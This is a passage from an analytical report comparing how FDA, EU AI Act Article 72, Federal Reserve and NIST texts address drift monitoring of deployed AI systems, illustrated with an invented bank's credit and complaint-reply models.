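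The clearest official reference to a changing standard is in the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked how organisations measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The FDA listed "changes to clinical guidelines" among the factors that may affect how a system behaves in practice. But when the definition of sepsis changes, a sepsis model may behave exactly as before, and some of its alerts will be wrong under the new definition.

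The request also uses data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing. The difference matters because the FDA's example of managing drift, "detecting changes in input and output", can reveal data drift but may miss concept drift, which can leave both unchanged. Other questions in the request cover clinical outcomes, which could reveal concept drift.

The FDA requested comments on what should trigger closer evaluation and how organisations respond when performance declines. It said the request was for discussion only and was neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

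Manufacturers can fairly reply that their existing quality systems are enough for failures that people notice, such as the flood of sepsis alerts that nurses in Michigan reported in 2020, because manufacturers already have to investigate complaints and correct faults. But a complaints process depends on somebody seeing a problem, and no single patient's result could have exposed the growing error in EuroSCORE's predictions of death after heart surgery. Finding that error required comparing predictions with outcomes across many operations, which a quality system includes only if the manufacturer has planned for it.

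### Article 72 of the EU's AI Act

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale and throughout its lifetime. The provider must be able to "evaluate the continuous compliance" of the system with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use but does not list sorting complaints, so the invented bank's loan model would probably count as high-risk and its mail system would not.

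The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the detail and timing of this duty. The original Article 72 required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The amended version calls only for guidance with a template, which the recitals describe as voluntary. Lawmakers wanted to give providers "more flexibility" to fit monitoring to their organisation. Providers must still have a plan and include it in their technical documentation.

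| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 72 formally begins to apply |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

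The amendment postponed the requirements but not Article 72, so providers currently have a formal duty to monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems launched before the requirements begin, unless their design later changes significantly. On the most natural reading, this exempts a credit model launched in 2026 from Article 72 as well, until such a change.

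That rule suits a product whose safety depends mainly on its design, but drift can make a system worse without any change in design. Suppose wages rise and the 2026 credit model starts to reject people who would repay. The model keeps its exemption, but if the provider makes a significant design change to fix the problem, the full set of requirements applies. A provider therefore has some reason to leave a drifting system alone, although bad lending decisions also cost it money.

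Record-keeping is also a weak point. Once the requirements apply, providers and deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months. An organisation that kept them for only that long could not re-score its March decisions in November.

### Three workshops and 87 papers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no power to supervise banks or hospitals, but its March 2026 report shows what people who monitor AI systems find difficult. For the report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, another with 26 invited experts from outside government, and the largest with 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted the remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from 87 papers.

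Participants complained that they lacked "high-quality ground truth datasets for performance measurement", meaning labels. They asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how far performance should fall before someone steps in. They also had trouble keeping up with a "changing policy landscape" that differs from place to place, and with "rapid releases from vendors" whose new features need checking against policy before anyone uses them.

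The evidence is limited because the team took notes instead of recording the sessions, and the number of remarks on a subject partly reflects who attended. The literature search also ended in June 2025, before most of the experiments on judge drift. Even so, the difficulties closely match the measured ones, especially the shortage of labels.

Participants also left open how often to monitor, and whether to do so on a schedule or in response to particular events. The evidence on drift supports doing both. An event with a known date, such as an amendment or a model's retirement, can trigger an immediate check, but only regular audits of random cases are likely to catch a change that comes without warning.

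### The texts compared with the six kinds of change

This table compares four texts with the checks that would reveal each kind of drift. "Expressly" means that the text mentions the subject, even if only as a question or a difficulty.

| What to check | Federal Reserve | FDA | AI Act, Article 72 | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (data drift) | Expressly: "clients, data relevance" | Expressly: "changes in input and output" | By implication: "performance" | Expressly: "data drift" |
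| Outcomes (concept drift) | Expressly: "real-world outcomes" | Expressly: "clinical outcomes" | By implication: "performance" | Expressly: "ground truth" |
| Whether the rule is current (change of standard) | By implication: "fit for purpose" | Expressly: "changes to clinical guidelines" | Partly: "continuous compliance" | Expressly: "changing policy landscape" |
| The rubric (rubric drift) | By implication: "effective challenge" | By implication: how metrics are "defined, and weighted" | Not at all | By implication: "unclear what exactly to monitor" |
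| The judge (judge drift) | Not at all | By implication: "automated monitoring approaches" | Not at all | Expressly: "model as a judge" |
| Vendor updates (system change) | By implication: "continue to be reliable" | Not at all | By implication: "interaction with other AI systems" | Expressly: "rapid releases from vendors" |

The last column has the widest coverage, but it comes from a list of difficulties, which creates no duties. Even there, the judge appears only because participants asked how human labelling should work alongside it.

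The other texts don't mention a judge, partly because of when they were written and what they were written for. A model that predicts loan defaults needs no judge, because its predictions can be checked against whether borrowers repay. The Federal Reserve advises banks to consider risks that arise when several models depend on one another or share the same assumptions. That description would fit a drafting system and a judge built on the same vendor's model well, but the guidance excludes both.

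Article 72 is rated only "partly" for changes in the rule because it refers only to compliance with the AI Act. If a consumer credit law changed what a lender must tell a rejected applicant, Article 72 would cover the change only indirectly, for example through the Act's accuracy requirement.

The invented bank's amended refund rule shows how drift can go undetected. From 1 September, 70% of replies met the standard while the dashboard showed 95%. Suppose the bank had chosen to apply SR 26-2 to its drafting system anyway. Its inputs had not changed, and an outcomes analysis using labels made under the March rule would have found nothing wrong. The bank could have followed the guidance in good faith and still reported 95%, because the guidance includes no check of which version of a rule a label reflects.

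### Flexible principles or specific duties

One argument for flexible principles is that AI changes quickly. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today "are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". Useful measures also differ between uses, so a rule that suits a credit default model may be meaningless for a chatbot. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 as making room for responsible innovation. The article criticizes the guidance but accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

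A specific duty can also become a bad rubric. Suppose a regulator required every lender to keep its population stability index below 0.1. Compliance would be easy to check, but a lender could meet the limit while its model got worse, because the index does not use outcomes. Lenders might put their effort into keeping the index low instead of collecting labels.

The case for specific duties is that voluntary monitoring often doesn't happen. Dolin and colleagues, for example, point out a shortage of surveillance plans for AI healthcare tools. Monitoring costs money, and a company that looks for drift may find problems it then has to fix. Participants in the NIST workshops cited competitive pressure and a lack of requirements or incentives for developers and deployers to worry about harm.

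Vague guidance can also leave banks uncertain. The American Banker article criticizes regulators for removing a framework without replacing it, and predicts that examiners will still ask questions. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule even though the agencies issued it as guidance. Banks may therefore doubt that the new text is as optional as it appears.

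Some politicians want to go further. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies, which have kept agentic AI outside their guidance. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator was mainly concerned about cyberattacks, but the same policies would affect an examiner who found that a bank had never checked its judge.

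The two cases mostly concern different kinds of rule, so they conflict less than they seem to. The arguments for flexibility are strongest against rules that fix a metric, a threshold or a statistical test, because these quickly become outdated. They are much weaker against a duty to keep the records needed for re-scoring, or to check a system again when its rule, rubric, judge or underlying model changes. Such duties would suit a default model and a chatbot equally well, and a regulator wouldn't have to rewrite them whenever a better test appeared. They would not catch concept drift, which happens without a triggering event, so a regulator would also have to require organisations to label some random cases, and let each organisation choose and justify the number.

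The remaining objection is cost, particularly for small banks. A duty to check after every change could become a formality if it covered each corrected typing error, so it would need to exempt changes that plainly can't affect a verdict. For a change that does matter, such as the refund amendment, some 20 hours of reading is well worth doing to stop about 6,000 non-compliant replies a week.
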